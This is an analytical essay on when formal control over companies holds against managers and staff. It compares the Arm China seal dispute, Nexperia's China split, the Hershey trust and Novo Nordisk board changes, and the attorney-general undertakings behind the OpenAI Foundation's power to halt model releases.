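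The board voted to remove Wu on 4 June 2020, by seven votes to one according to SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century*. Wu had set up his own investment firm, and SemiAnalysis says he offered Arm China's customers discounts if they invested in it. He denied any conflict of interest. Hours after Arm announced his removal, Arm China said he was still in charge, according to Caixin Global's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020). TechNode's *Arm China defies UK parent to keep CEO* (2020) quotes the company's statement that "there are no leadership changes happening at Arm China."

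Wu argued that the board meeting was not properly convened. A Chinese lawyer told Caixin that the chairman normally calls such meetings, but if he ignores a valid request for one, half the directors can meet without him and decide by majority. A person close to the board said a Beijing law firm had supervised the procedure. The board's case looks stronger, but an engineer reading the two statements had no way to check which side was right.

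Banks and officials had a simpler test, which was to check the company's seal and its legal representative. A Chinese company's official seal, or "chop", works like a formal signature when stamped on a document, as PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* explains. The legal representative is one person who can act in the company's name and who is listed in a government register. A bank clerk who receives a payment order can check the stamp and the registered name in minutes, but cannot judge whether a board meeting was valid.

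Wu held the seal and was still the registered legal representative. Caixin reported that he could use the seal to block any change to the register. The board therefore needed the seal to register a new legal representative, but couldn't have another seal made until one was registered.

### Why an employee might follow the register

Suppose an engineer at Arm China is 90% sure that the board's vote was lawful, but thinks the board has only a 30% chance of ending up in charge because the bank, the landlord and her own manager still deal with Wu. With the payoffs from the illustrative model, obeying the board is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 to her, and obeying Wu is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. Her 90% confidence that the vote was lawful doesn't affect either result. If the name on the register then changes and she raises her estimate of the board's chance to 80%, obeying the board is worth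 2.8 and obeying Wu is worth −0.2.

A register can serve as a focal point in this way because it lists one name and everyone can look it up. The experiments on announcements did not include rival messages, but Arm China had two from the first day, and employees could not tell from either what their colleagues would do. Both sides treated the register as important. The statement reported in Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says* stressed that Wu remained the legal representative, and when the register changed two years later, his side attacked how officials had changed it.

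Nobody recorded why the staff kept working for Wu, and they may have had other reasons. He had led the business for 11 years, while one of his two proposed replacements was new to Arm. He also controlled the building. *Arm China asks Beijing government to intervene in row with Arm UK* (Manners, 2020) cites reports that he hired his own guards and kept the board's representatives out.

On 28 July 2020, Arm China published a letter signed by more than 200 employees, asking the government to "protect this strategic asset". According to Caixin Global's *Arm China Asks Beijing to Intervene in Row With U.K. Parent* (2020), the company tagged dozens of governments, courts and police authorities when it posted the letter on the social network Weibo. Arm China's staff were appealing to the officials who kept the company register, whereas OpenAI's staff addressed their letter to the board they wanted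 to remove. Arm responded that Wu was "creating a culture of fear and confusion" among employees, as NDTV's *Creating A Culture Of Fear* (2020) reported, so the signatures may be weak evidence of what the signatories believed.

Arm could have pressured Wu by withholding its technology, but it would have lost a lot of revenue. Arm China said it brought in as much as 27% of Arm's licensing business worldwide.

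### April 2022: a new name on the register

The deadlock became a bigger problem once SoftBank wanted to list Arm on the stock market, because it made Arm China hard to audit, as IT Pro's *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO* notes. In April 2022 Arm went to court for new registration documents and a new seal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. On 29 April, Arm (2022) and the other main shareholders announced that the board had unanimously appointed two chief executives, Liu Renchen and Eric Chen, and that the authorities in Shenzhen had accepted Liu as legal representative.

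Wu's side resisted much as it had before. Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On* describes two emails its reporters received on the same day. One, in Arm China's name, confirmed the appointments. In the other, Wu said the board had never met to make them. The official register already showed Liu, but a commercial website that republishes company data still showed Wu, so even this focal point was briefly unclear. Goh and Lee (2022) reported that a letter on Arm China's WeChat account opposed the change and alleged flaws in the registration. *ARM China staff post open letter pledging loyalty to Allen Wu* (Clarke, 2022) reports that staff also posted an open letter on the company's website.

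This time the resistance failed. On 6 May, eight days after the registration, Liu and Chen addressed the staff at an online meeting. Li (2022) reports that Liu promised Arm China would stay independent, with a Chinese investor holding the majority. That gave employees who had feared a British takeover less reason to defend Wu.

Staff had therefore publicly backed Wu in both years. He kept control in 2020, when the register named him, and lost it in 2022, when the register named Liu. This suggests that the register mattered more than the letters. But it may not have worked by changing what employees expected of one another, because the new entry also gave Liu direct legal power over the company's money and contracts.

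### Nexperia: a court order that stopped at the border

Nexperia makes simple chips, many of them for cars. Its head office is in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and it belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Most of its silicon wafers came from its plants in Germany and Britain, and workers in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, which they packaged and tested.

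In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng stayed in his post, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he accused Zhang of moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a company of his own. The minister denied having taken control of Nexperia. His order let him block decisions that could damage its production or know-how.

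Three senior executives, including finance chief Stefan Tilger, went to court the next day, as Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit* reported. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies, suspended Zhang Xuezheng. It appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but had lost nearly all its votes. Tilger became interim chief executive.

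Few oversight bodies could expect a faster or more thorough outside enforcer. But on 4 October, three days before the ruling, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting certain products, so Chinese employees could already see that their government objected to the Dutch actions.

On 18 October Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees, in a public post on WeChat, to keep following the unit's instructions. The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ* quotes the post as saying that "everyone has the right to refuse" an outside instruction that lacks the approval of the Chinese company's legal representative, even if it arrives through the usual email and messaging systems. The post gave all employees the same test for a valid order and let them know that their colleagues had it too. The unit also promised that refusing would not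 count as a breach of discipline, which made it less risky to defy the head office.

This went well beyond downplaying, since local managers were openly telling staff that they need not obey. Nobody measured how many Chinese employees were still taking orders from Nijmegen on 17 October, two weeks after the export ban, so we can't tell whether the managers' words destroyed the head office's authority or whether staff had already stopped following it.

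### Wages, wafers and bank accounts

Both sides understood that staff would watch who paid them. On 17 October the Chinese unit told customers that the head office was going to stop paying its staff and had cut off its computer access. cnyes' *荷蘭安世否認 棄中、停薪傳聞* reports that the head office told Nikkei this was false. Two days later, the head office said that Chinese employees still had their wages and computer access.

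By mid-November the head office had also accused the Chinese managers of taking the local companies' seals without cause, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them (Nexperia, *Update on company developments*, 2025). If the accusation is true, it shows how a seal can give managers practical control. Managers with a recognised stamp can open an account, collect customers' money and pay wages from it, after which employees no longer depend on the head office.

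The head office also had leverage, because it controlled the European wafers. On 26 October it stopped supplying them to the assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China, saying the plant had not paid, according to Malay Mail's *Nexperia suspends wafer shipments, citing lack of payment* (2025). Caixin Global's *Nexperia Halts Wafer Supply to Chinese Unit Amid Deepening Spat* (2025) reported that the Chinese unit denied breaking any agreement and said the head office owed it 1 billion yuan, about $137 million. The plant had handled about half of Nexperia's volume, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025), or about 70%, according to a later figure from the Chinese unit. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips.

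The cutoff did not make the Chinese managers obey the head office again. They looked for other wafers, and by August 2026 they were mass-producing chips on larger, 12-inch ones. The change took under 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily. That figure comes from the unit's top executive, speaking at a product launch, so it may be flattering. Meanwhile, the head office has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. As each half learned to operate without the other, its staff had less reason to care about the other's orders.

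### Two courts with two sets of penalties

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an investigation of Nexperia and kept its earlier measures in place. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, roughly $300 million. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze affected only Chinese entities over which it "has no control". That autumn the head office could not get financial data from its Chinese subsidiaries, and it sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang Xuezheng for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

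On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further and ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Wingtech, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the penalty for most breaches is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million overall. If Wingtech ignored one daily obligation completely, it would reach the €100 million cap after 20 days and pay nothing more for continuing to ignore it.

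Wingtech said it would appeal and that the Dutch court's ruling had no legal effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helped breach the Chinese court's orders could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A manager in Dongguan may therefore have to disobey one court to obey the other, and only the Chinese court can send officers to her office.

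The two sides now disagree about whether to make the division permanent. Wingtech says the officials appointed by the Dutch court proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are seeking to split the company. According to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), Tilger said in November that the halves could still reunite, but that Wingtech should receive compensation if they do not.

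### Did the Chinese state simply decide?

A sceptic could say that the business in China was controlled by whoever had the Chinese state's support, or at least its tolerance, whatever employees expected. Che wrote that the Arm dispute ended "with the apparent help of the Chinese government". The new legal representative sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee, and his co-chief executive had led SoftBank's talks with the government. On this view, a seal and a register matter only because officials and courts accept them, and staff who follow them are really obeying the state.

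This reading fits Nexperia well. The company split at the Chinese border, and the Dutch court could not enforce its orders at the Chinese plants that broke away. In the illustrative model, a Dutch order has almost no chance of outside enforcement in Dongguan and is likely to be blocked by local authorities, so employees there defy it whatever they expect their colleagues to do. In Nijmegen, the same order is nearly certain to stand. Expectations about colleagues probably made little difference in either city.

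State power explains less about the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, which neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government rules. Managers there kept following the head office, perhaps because it still sent them wafers and money, or because they assumed that local courts would recognise the Dutch parent. The split also outlasted some of the government measures. In November 2025 China began to allow exports again and the Dutch minister suspended his order, but three months later The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* noted that the standoff was continuing. This is only a partial test of whether the split depended on state power, because the Dutch court's measures stayed in force throughout.

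Arm China is harder for the sceptic to explain. No Chinese authority publicly ruled in Wu's favour during the 23 months he stayed in charge after the board dismissed him, and the venture's investors included state-backed funds. Wu stayed on the register because he was already on it and could block a change. State power explains why the register mattered, but not why Wu remained on it.

A sceptic can answer that officials made a decision by not acting. They could perhaps have accepted the board's choice in June 2020 without the seal, and they may have liked Wu, the chief executive, because he called the venture Chinese-controlled and, according to local media, promised to keep working with Huawei, the Chinese technology company under American sanctions. They never published their reasons. If they did prefer Wu, the seal helped him but was not the source of his power. But if they were only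 waiting for the shareholders to settle the dispute, the board might have replaced him within days had it secured the seal before the vote.

American companies have no official seal, but authority over bank accounts and administrator passwords gives its holder some of the same power. A board can arrange to transfer both at the moment it dismisses someone, so staff would not have to guess which of two chief executives will be able to pay them.

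## Hershey and Novo Nordisk: trusts with a majority of votes

Arm and Nexperia struggled to get Chinese officials to act on their legal rights. The charitable bodies that control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk are in an easier position, since each holds more than 70% of the votes in a company in its own country. The Hershey trust used its votes to replace most of the company's directors in 2007, and Novo Nordisk's foundation did much the same in 2025. But the Hershey trust tried and failed to sell the company in 2002.

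### Most of the votes with a minority of the shares

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphans in 1909, and in 1918 he gave control of his chocolate company to the trust that funds the school. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007) reports that by 2002 the trust owned 32% of the shares but held 77% of the votes, because the company has two classes of stock.

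The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) says it holds more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70% of the votes. The company's A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) Status update summary* (2026). If a quarter of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, that quarter has about 77% of the votes. This matches the foundation's share of the votes as reported in Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

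### 2002: the town against the trust

In 2002 the trust had 57% of its $5.8 billion in Hershey shares, so a few bad years at the company could have hurt the school. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. The trustees decided to sell the trust's controlling stake and asked the company to find a buyer. When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July, the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

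Hershey's managers ran the auction as the trust asked, but according to PRovoke Media, they made their discomfort clear to staff while refusing to comment in the press. The chief executive, Richard Lenny, recorded a message telling employees that the sale was "not his doing". Employees therefore knew that they could oppose the trust without opposing their bosses.

Opposition grew within days. The school's alumni association asked the attorney general, Mike Fisher, to remove the trust's leaders. Six former trustees spoke out against the sale, including Richard Zimmerman, who had once run the company. Fisher, who was running for governor, and his opponent both opposed the sale. Residents held a rally on 2 August and put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". By 5 August the share price had lost about two-fifths of its gain, although nobody had yet gone to court. The wider market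 may explain part of the fall, but investors probably also thought the protests could stop the sale.

Klick and Sitkoff mention no strike over the sale in their day-by-day account. A strike would have damaged the company the protesters were trying to protect, and they soon had a more powerful ally.

### An attorney general who could say no

Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises the state's charitable trusts. Fisher blocked the trust's decision instead of acting as an outside enforcer for the trust. In the illustrative model, blocking the decision has the same effect as an override.

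On 12 August he asked a local court to require its approval for any sale, and later asked for an injunction. At the hearing on 3 September, Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close older plants, probably starting with the main one in Hershey. The trust's investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's, but admitted that the school had never run short of money. The next day Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from entering any agreement or understanding that could commit them to a sale.

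Morgan's full reasoning appears with Colins's appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). Morgan held that the attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public even if the trust deed allows it. The appeal judges upheld the injunction four to one because Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for keeping things as they were until he could rule on the whole case. They did not decide whether he was right about the attorney general's power.

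The dissenting judge, Dan Pellegrini, objected that the deed gave the trustees sole authority over investments. He argued that an attorney general who could step in before the trustees had even agreed to a sale could join in the decisions of every charity in the state. The objection is serious because nothing in the deed required the trust to keep the shares, and many lawyers had expected the trust to win. But the trust's power over the company, which came from its 77% of the votes, did not extend to the officials who supervised the trust.

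### Ten votes to seven

The chewing-gum maker Wrigley bid $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and Nestlé and Cadbury jointly bid $10.5 billion. The 17 trustees met on 17 September and argued for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard. Just before midnight the trustees voted 10–7 to reject every bid. The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day, and Hershey's share price fell from $73.81 to $65.

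That fall suggests investors had still thought the sale might happen. If they expected the shares to be worth $65 without a sale and at most $89 with one, a price of $73.81 means they gave the sale at least a 37% chance.

Robert Vowler, the president of the trust company, said the trustees had decided against the sale on financial grounds. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*, he says that Wrigley wanted to pay partly in shares, which would not have diversified the trust's investments enough, and that the other bid was too low. The court case, he said, was only "in the back of people's minds". The financial objections were real, but the trustees could have kept negotiating while they waited for the courts. Klick and Sitkoff cite reports that the trustees felt overwhelmed by the community's outcry, so the pressure probably mattered more than Vowler allowed.

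The protests therefore seem to have given a candidate for governor a good reason to go to court and to have made the trustees less willing to wait for the result. In the model's terms, the chance of an override rose as more people spoke out.

Fisher lost the election but announced a week later that trustees would be leaving. Klick and Sitkoff write that the seven who had voted to continue with the sale stepped down, although the New York Times headline they cite reports ten departures. The four new trustees all came from central Pennsylvania, whereas only four of the 17 previous trustees had lived near Hershey. Morgan had criticised the board as "distant and disconnected" from the charities it served.

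The state also changed its law. A charitable trust that received control of a listed company from its founder must now warn the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling it. If the attorney general objects, the trustees need "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

The attorney general still had power over the trust in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported a settlement under which trustees would serve at most ten years and three of them would leave by the end of the year. The snack maker Mondelez made an offer for Hershey around the same time, and Fortune (2016) noted that the state could overrule the trust if the trust chose to sell.

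### 2007: the same trust replaces the board

Five years after the failed sale, the trust used its votes for something other than a sale. Profits had disappointed, and the trust had tried to revive merger talks with Cadbury without Lenny's knowledge, according to The Independent. Lenny announced that he was leaving, and on 10 October 2007 the trust publicly called the company's performance unsatisfactory.

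On 11 November six directors resigned at the trust's request and two more left of their own accord. The Hershey Company's *Form 8-K* (2007) shows that the trust needed little from anyone else. It acted by written consent, which requires no shareholders' meeting, and in one day it changed the bylaws, enlarged the board from 11 seats to 13 and appointed eight directors. The company briefly had fewer independent directors than stock exchange rules required, but had fixed this by 16 November. David West, who was about to succeed Lenny, said he looked forward to working with the new board.

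The trust held 79% of the votes by then, according to the Taipei Times (2007), almost the same share as in 2002, so its voting power cannot explain why it succeeded this time. A new board did not threaten the town the way a sale had. Residents therefore had little reason to protest, and the attorney general had little reason to step in.

### Novo Nordisk, 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Its shares had lost about half their value in 2025 as its rival Eli Lilly gained ground. Fortune (2025) reported that when the company replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar that year, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the board as an observer. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016.

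The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that shareholders would elect new directors. The chair, Helge Lund, said the board had taken into account the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand again.

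If the directors had stood for election, they would have lost, because the foundation's 77% of the votes was enough to win even if every other shareholder had opposed it. Lund's explanation made clear to staff and investors that the foundation had the power to decide and that the board would not fight it. This probably made the handover calmer, but the foundation did not need it to win.

Reuters reported that some investors disliked the idea of one man chairing both the foundation and the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason. The California teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). But the Norwegian fund owned 1.79% of the shares, which would carry well under 1% of the votes if they were all B shares.

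Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, along with three other new directors. He promised to look after "all shareholders of the company" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Shareholders re-elected him at the next annual meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

Staff and executives do not appear to have resisted. The four directors elected by employees stayed on and took committee seats under Sørensen. The foundation had said that it fully supported Doustdar and his plans, so managers had no leader to defend. Trying to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep would have been a harder test of the foundation's control.

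| | Hershey, 2002 | Hershey, 2007 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of votes** | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| **Decision** | Sell the company | Replace most directors | Replace most directors |
| **Managers** | Ran the auction unhappily | Cooperated | Had the foundation's support |
| **Staff** | Protested with residents | No known resistance | No known resistance |
| **Other investors** | Welcomed the sale | No known resistance | A few objected |
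| **Attorney general or court** | Blocked the sale | Did not intervene | Did not intervene |
| **Result** | Trust gave up | New board | New board |

### Whose money the decision costs

Fried and Reiter, who criticised the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk have been calmer because the bodies that control them mostly want what other investors want, which is a profitable company. The Hershey trustees have to raise money for a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first objective is to give the company's business and research a stable basis. Its other three are to support medical research, Danish hospitals and various good causes, all of which need the company's dividends.

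This fits 2007 and 2025, when each body replaced directors in the hope of better results. Investors had no strong reason to organise a revolt or to offer managers and staff jobs elsewhere, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. But in 2002 investors supported the trust and it still lost. Investors' support removes one source of resistance but doesn't help much against an official who can go to court.

The interests are not identical either. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that news of the sale raised Hershey's share price by over 25% more than market movements would explain, and that blocking it cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Investors evidently expected the company to be worth more under another owner. Some of that extra value would probably have come from the job cuts the town feared, so it doesn't measure what the public lost.

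Neither case tested the kind of order an AI company's oversight body may have to give, such as delaying a profitable product for safety. A majority of votes would let the body appoint directors who agree with the delay, but those directors would still need the engineers' cooperation, as OpenAI's directors did.

### The orders nobody hears about

Newspapers and scholars pay much more attention to fights over control than to cases where people obey. By 2007 the failed Hershey sale had been the subject of a law article, a student note and a business-school case, besides Klick and Sitkoff's paper. The trust's votes also decide who fills most of Hershey's board in ordinary years, but those elections attract little interest.

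Selective reporting can badly distort any estimate of how often formal control fails. Suppose oversight bodies give 1,000 orders and people obey 950 of them. If the press reports 45 of the 50 failures but only 19 of the successes, a reader who collects all 64 published cases will conclude that control fails 70% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Arm China all became well known because somebody refused to go along, so although they show how control can fail, they are poor evidence of how often it does. Fried and Reiter mention that foundations control many successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, and few of these are known for boardroom revolts.

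A lack of open conflict can also hide weakness, because a body that expects to lose may never give the order. Twenty years without an open fight at Ben & Jerry's did not show that its board could win one against Unilever. Cases in which people obeyed an order they disliked, as Novo Nordisk's directors did when they gave up their seats, are better evidence of control. A fairer count would start from a full list of foundation-controlled companies, perhaps in Denmark, and look for every serious disagreement between a foundation and its company, including those the foundation dropped.

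## OpenAI since 2025: attorneys general as outside enforcers

Pennsylvania's attorney general used his power over charities to stop the Hershey trust from selling its company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have similar power over OpenAI's nonprofit, and in October 2025 they used it to obtain written promises that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had no such promises to rely on. The promises make it more likely that an order to halt a product would hold even if staff opposed it, but they help much less in enforcing an order to dismiss a chief executive.

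### What the foundation kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who had opposed the plan, compares it with the different version that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 after negotiating with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the business's directors and "can replace directors at any time".

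The foundation gets these rights from a special class of shares, Class N. It also received an ordinary financial stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Only the foundation can appoint directors of the business, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but of no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. This is a weak override. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, and the threshold counts all shares, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it. The foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors cannot remove the foundation's own directors, so Fried and Reiter still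 call those directors "fully insulated".

Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. It now takes two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors, according to trial papers reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The business had eight such directors in September 2026, so six would have to agree. If three refused, the foundation could replace them, but that would add a step to a process in which the 2023 board lost control within days.

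### What each state can demand

California's terms are in its attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them and explains that under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

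Both states secured the foundation's power over the business's directors and required those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business but can observe all its board meetings.

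| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular meetings** | Foundation directors twice a year, senior managers every quarter | Regular meetings with both |
| **21 days' notice** | Change of control, new mission, weaker Class N rights, or moving a headquarters out of California | The same, except for moving a headquarters |
| **Outside experts** | Foundation pays for them to review such changes | Foundation pays |
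| **Court action** | San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes | Attorney general can sue on behalf of the public |

The notice period gives California's attorney general no veto over a proposed change. If he objects, he has 21 days to persuade the foundation or go to court. He can ask for more information, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete. But the memorandum sets no fines and no deadline for a court to rule.

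Both parties must consent in writing to end the California agreement. The memorandum has no separate clause on amendments, but changing its terms would presumably also require both parties' consent. An elected attorney general could therefore agree to looser terms without asking a judge. The foundation's board can also decide by itself to give up the foundation's Class N shares, which would end most of the foundation's rights over the business. The state would probably get notice, since giving up the shares would amount to a change of control, but it would need legal grounds to object.

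The committee has somewhat better protection. The foundation must tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. It has also promised that the committee will keep the power to halt a release, so taking that power away would break the agreement even if the foundation gave notice.

Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general had already shown some willingness to resist OpenAI by refusing its original plan. But California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the final version in court. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, by a journalist who followed the negotiations, argues that they should have blocked it under the law and that their decision was really political. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California,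 although Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to do so. A future attorney general would face the same pressure in a dispute over a halted product.

### Halting a model and dismissing an executive

How much the states' backing helps the committee depends on what it orders. An order to halt a release requires people not to do something, and a judge can forbid the company to offer the model and punish managers who offer it anyway. Because customers mostly use OpenAI's models over the internet, a court could also order the company to withdraw a model it had already released. Angry engineers could resign, but they would have no right to take the model with them.

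A new chief executive, by contrast, needs people to work for her, and no court can order them to. Staff could also threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, before a court had ruled. Even the quick Hershey injunction took about three weeks.

In the illustrative model, suppose the chance of outside enforcement rose after the restructuring from 20% to 60% for a halted release and from 20% to 30% for a dismissal, while the chance of an override stayed at 10%. With the model's original payoffs, the halt holds whatever staff expect of one another. The dismissal still depends on those expectations, but the tipping point falls from 43% to 33%. These percentages are invented, and a halt might provoke less resistance than a dismissal anyway.

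California's contract is with the foundation, not the business. If managers ignored the committee, the foundation would be the obvious one to take them to court, because the memorandum requires a separate contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's safety decisions. The foundation could also replace the business's directors. The state could support the foundation, but its most direct power is over the foundation's own directors.

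That power matters most if the foundation does nothing. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would have to show that directors had breached their duty to the mission, which is difficult if the directors met, heard from experts and recorded a plausible reason. The attorneys general are therefore better placed to support a committee that wants to act than to replace its judgement with their own.

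### Something to point to

The undertakings could help even if nobody sues. The 2023 board gave staff little basis for judging its decision, but a committee that halted a release could cite a published paragraph giving it that power. The paragraph applies even when a model has passed its tests, so managers could not use the test results as grounds to proceed. In Weingast's terms, refusing to halt the release would be a clear breach.

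Some OpenAI staff seem to want the rule. Obsolete reports that employees said they were happy the nonprofit would stay in control. But the report is based on only a handful of conversations, and supporting nonprofit control in general is much easier than supporting a halt that delays your own project.

The memorandum also does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published a definition. The committee's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by the same advocates. The contract containing the approval right was not public either. If the committee and the managers disagreed about whether a decision concerned safety, an employee could not look up which side was right.

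A clear rule would not stop people from leaving either. Microsoft may even be better placed to take in OpenAI's staff than before. Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, so the staff could use more of that technology at Microsoft. But Microsoft would also lose a great deal on its 27% stake if OpenAI collapsed.

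### The same people on both boards

A more basic problem is that the foundation may never give an order that its business opposes. In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter were also directors of the business. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that the other nine are reviewing a board they sit on when the foundation's board reviews the business's.

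The two newest directors at that point, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, had joined both boards in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, links their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, though such ties don't show that a director would put them ahead of safety.

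Later that month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the business's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment came a few weeks before the states' late October deadline for a second foundation director without a seat on the business's board. (California's text calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Christiano serves the purpose at least as well.) If nobody else has left, two of the foundation's 11 directors now have no duties to the business's shareholders. They can ask awkward questions and put their objections on record, but they need four other directors to win a vote.

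The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. Not For Private Gain estimates that its stake was worth about $190 billion after OpenAI raised money in March 2026. A halt that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the foundation about $9.5 billion, and a long delay could make the warrant worthless. The directors must ignore such losses when they make safety decisions, but nobody can check whether they do.

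Ellen Aprill, a retired professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

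Jesse Fried has the opposite worry, that investors still cannot stop the directors from doing something drastic. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he argues that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He expects nothing "crazy" from the present directors but thinks their successors could be less accommodating.

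Fried is largely right about safety decisions, because the directors are not allowed to consider investors' losses when making them. On other matters they have less freedom than in 2023, because the business's directors now have to weigh shareholders' interests and need a larger majority to dismiss the chief executive. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board, which is an overstatement, because Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, is still on both boards.

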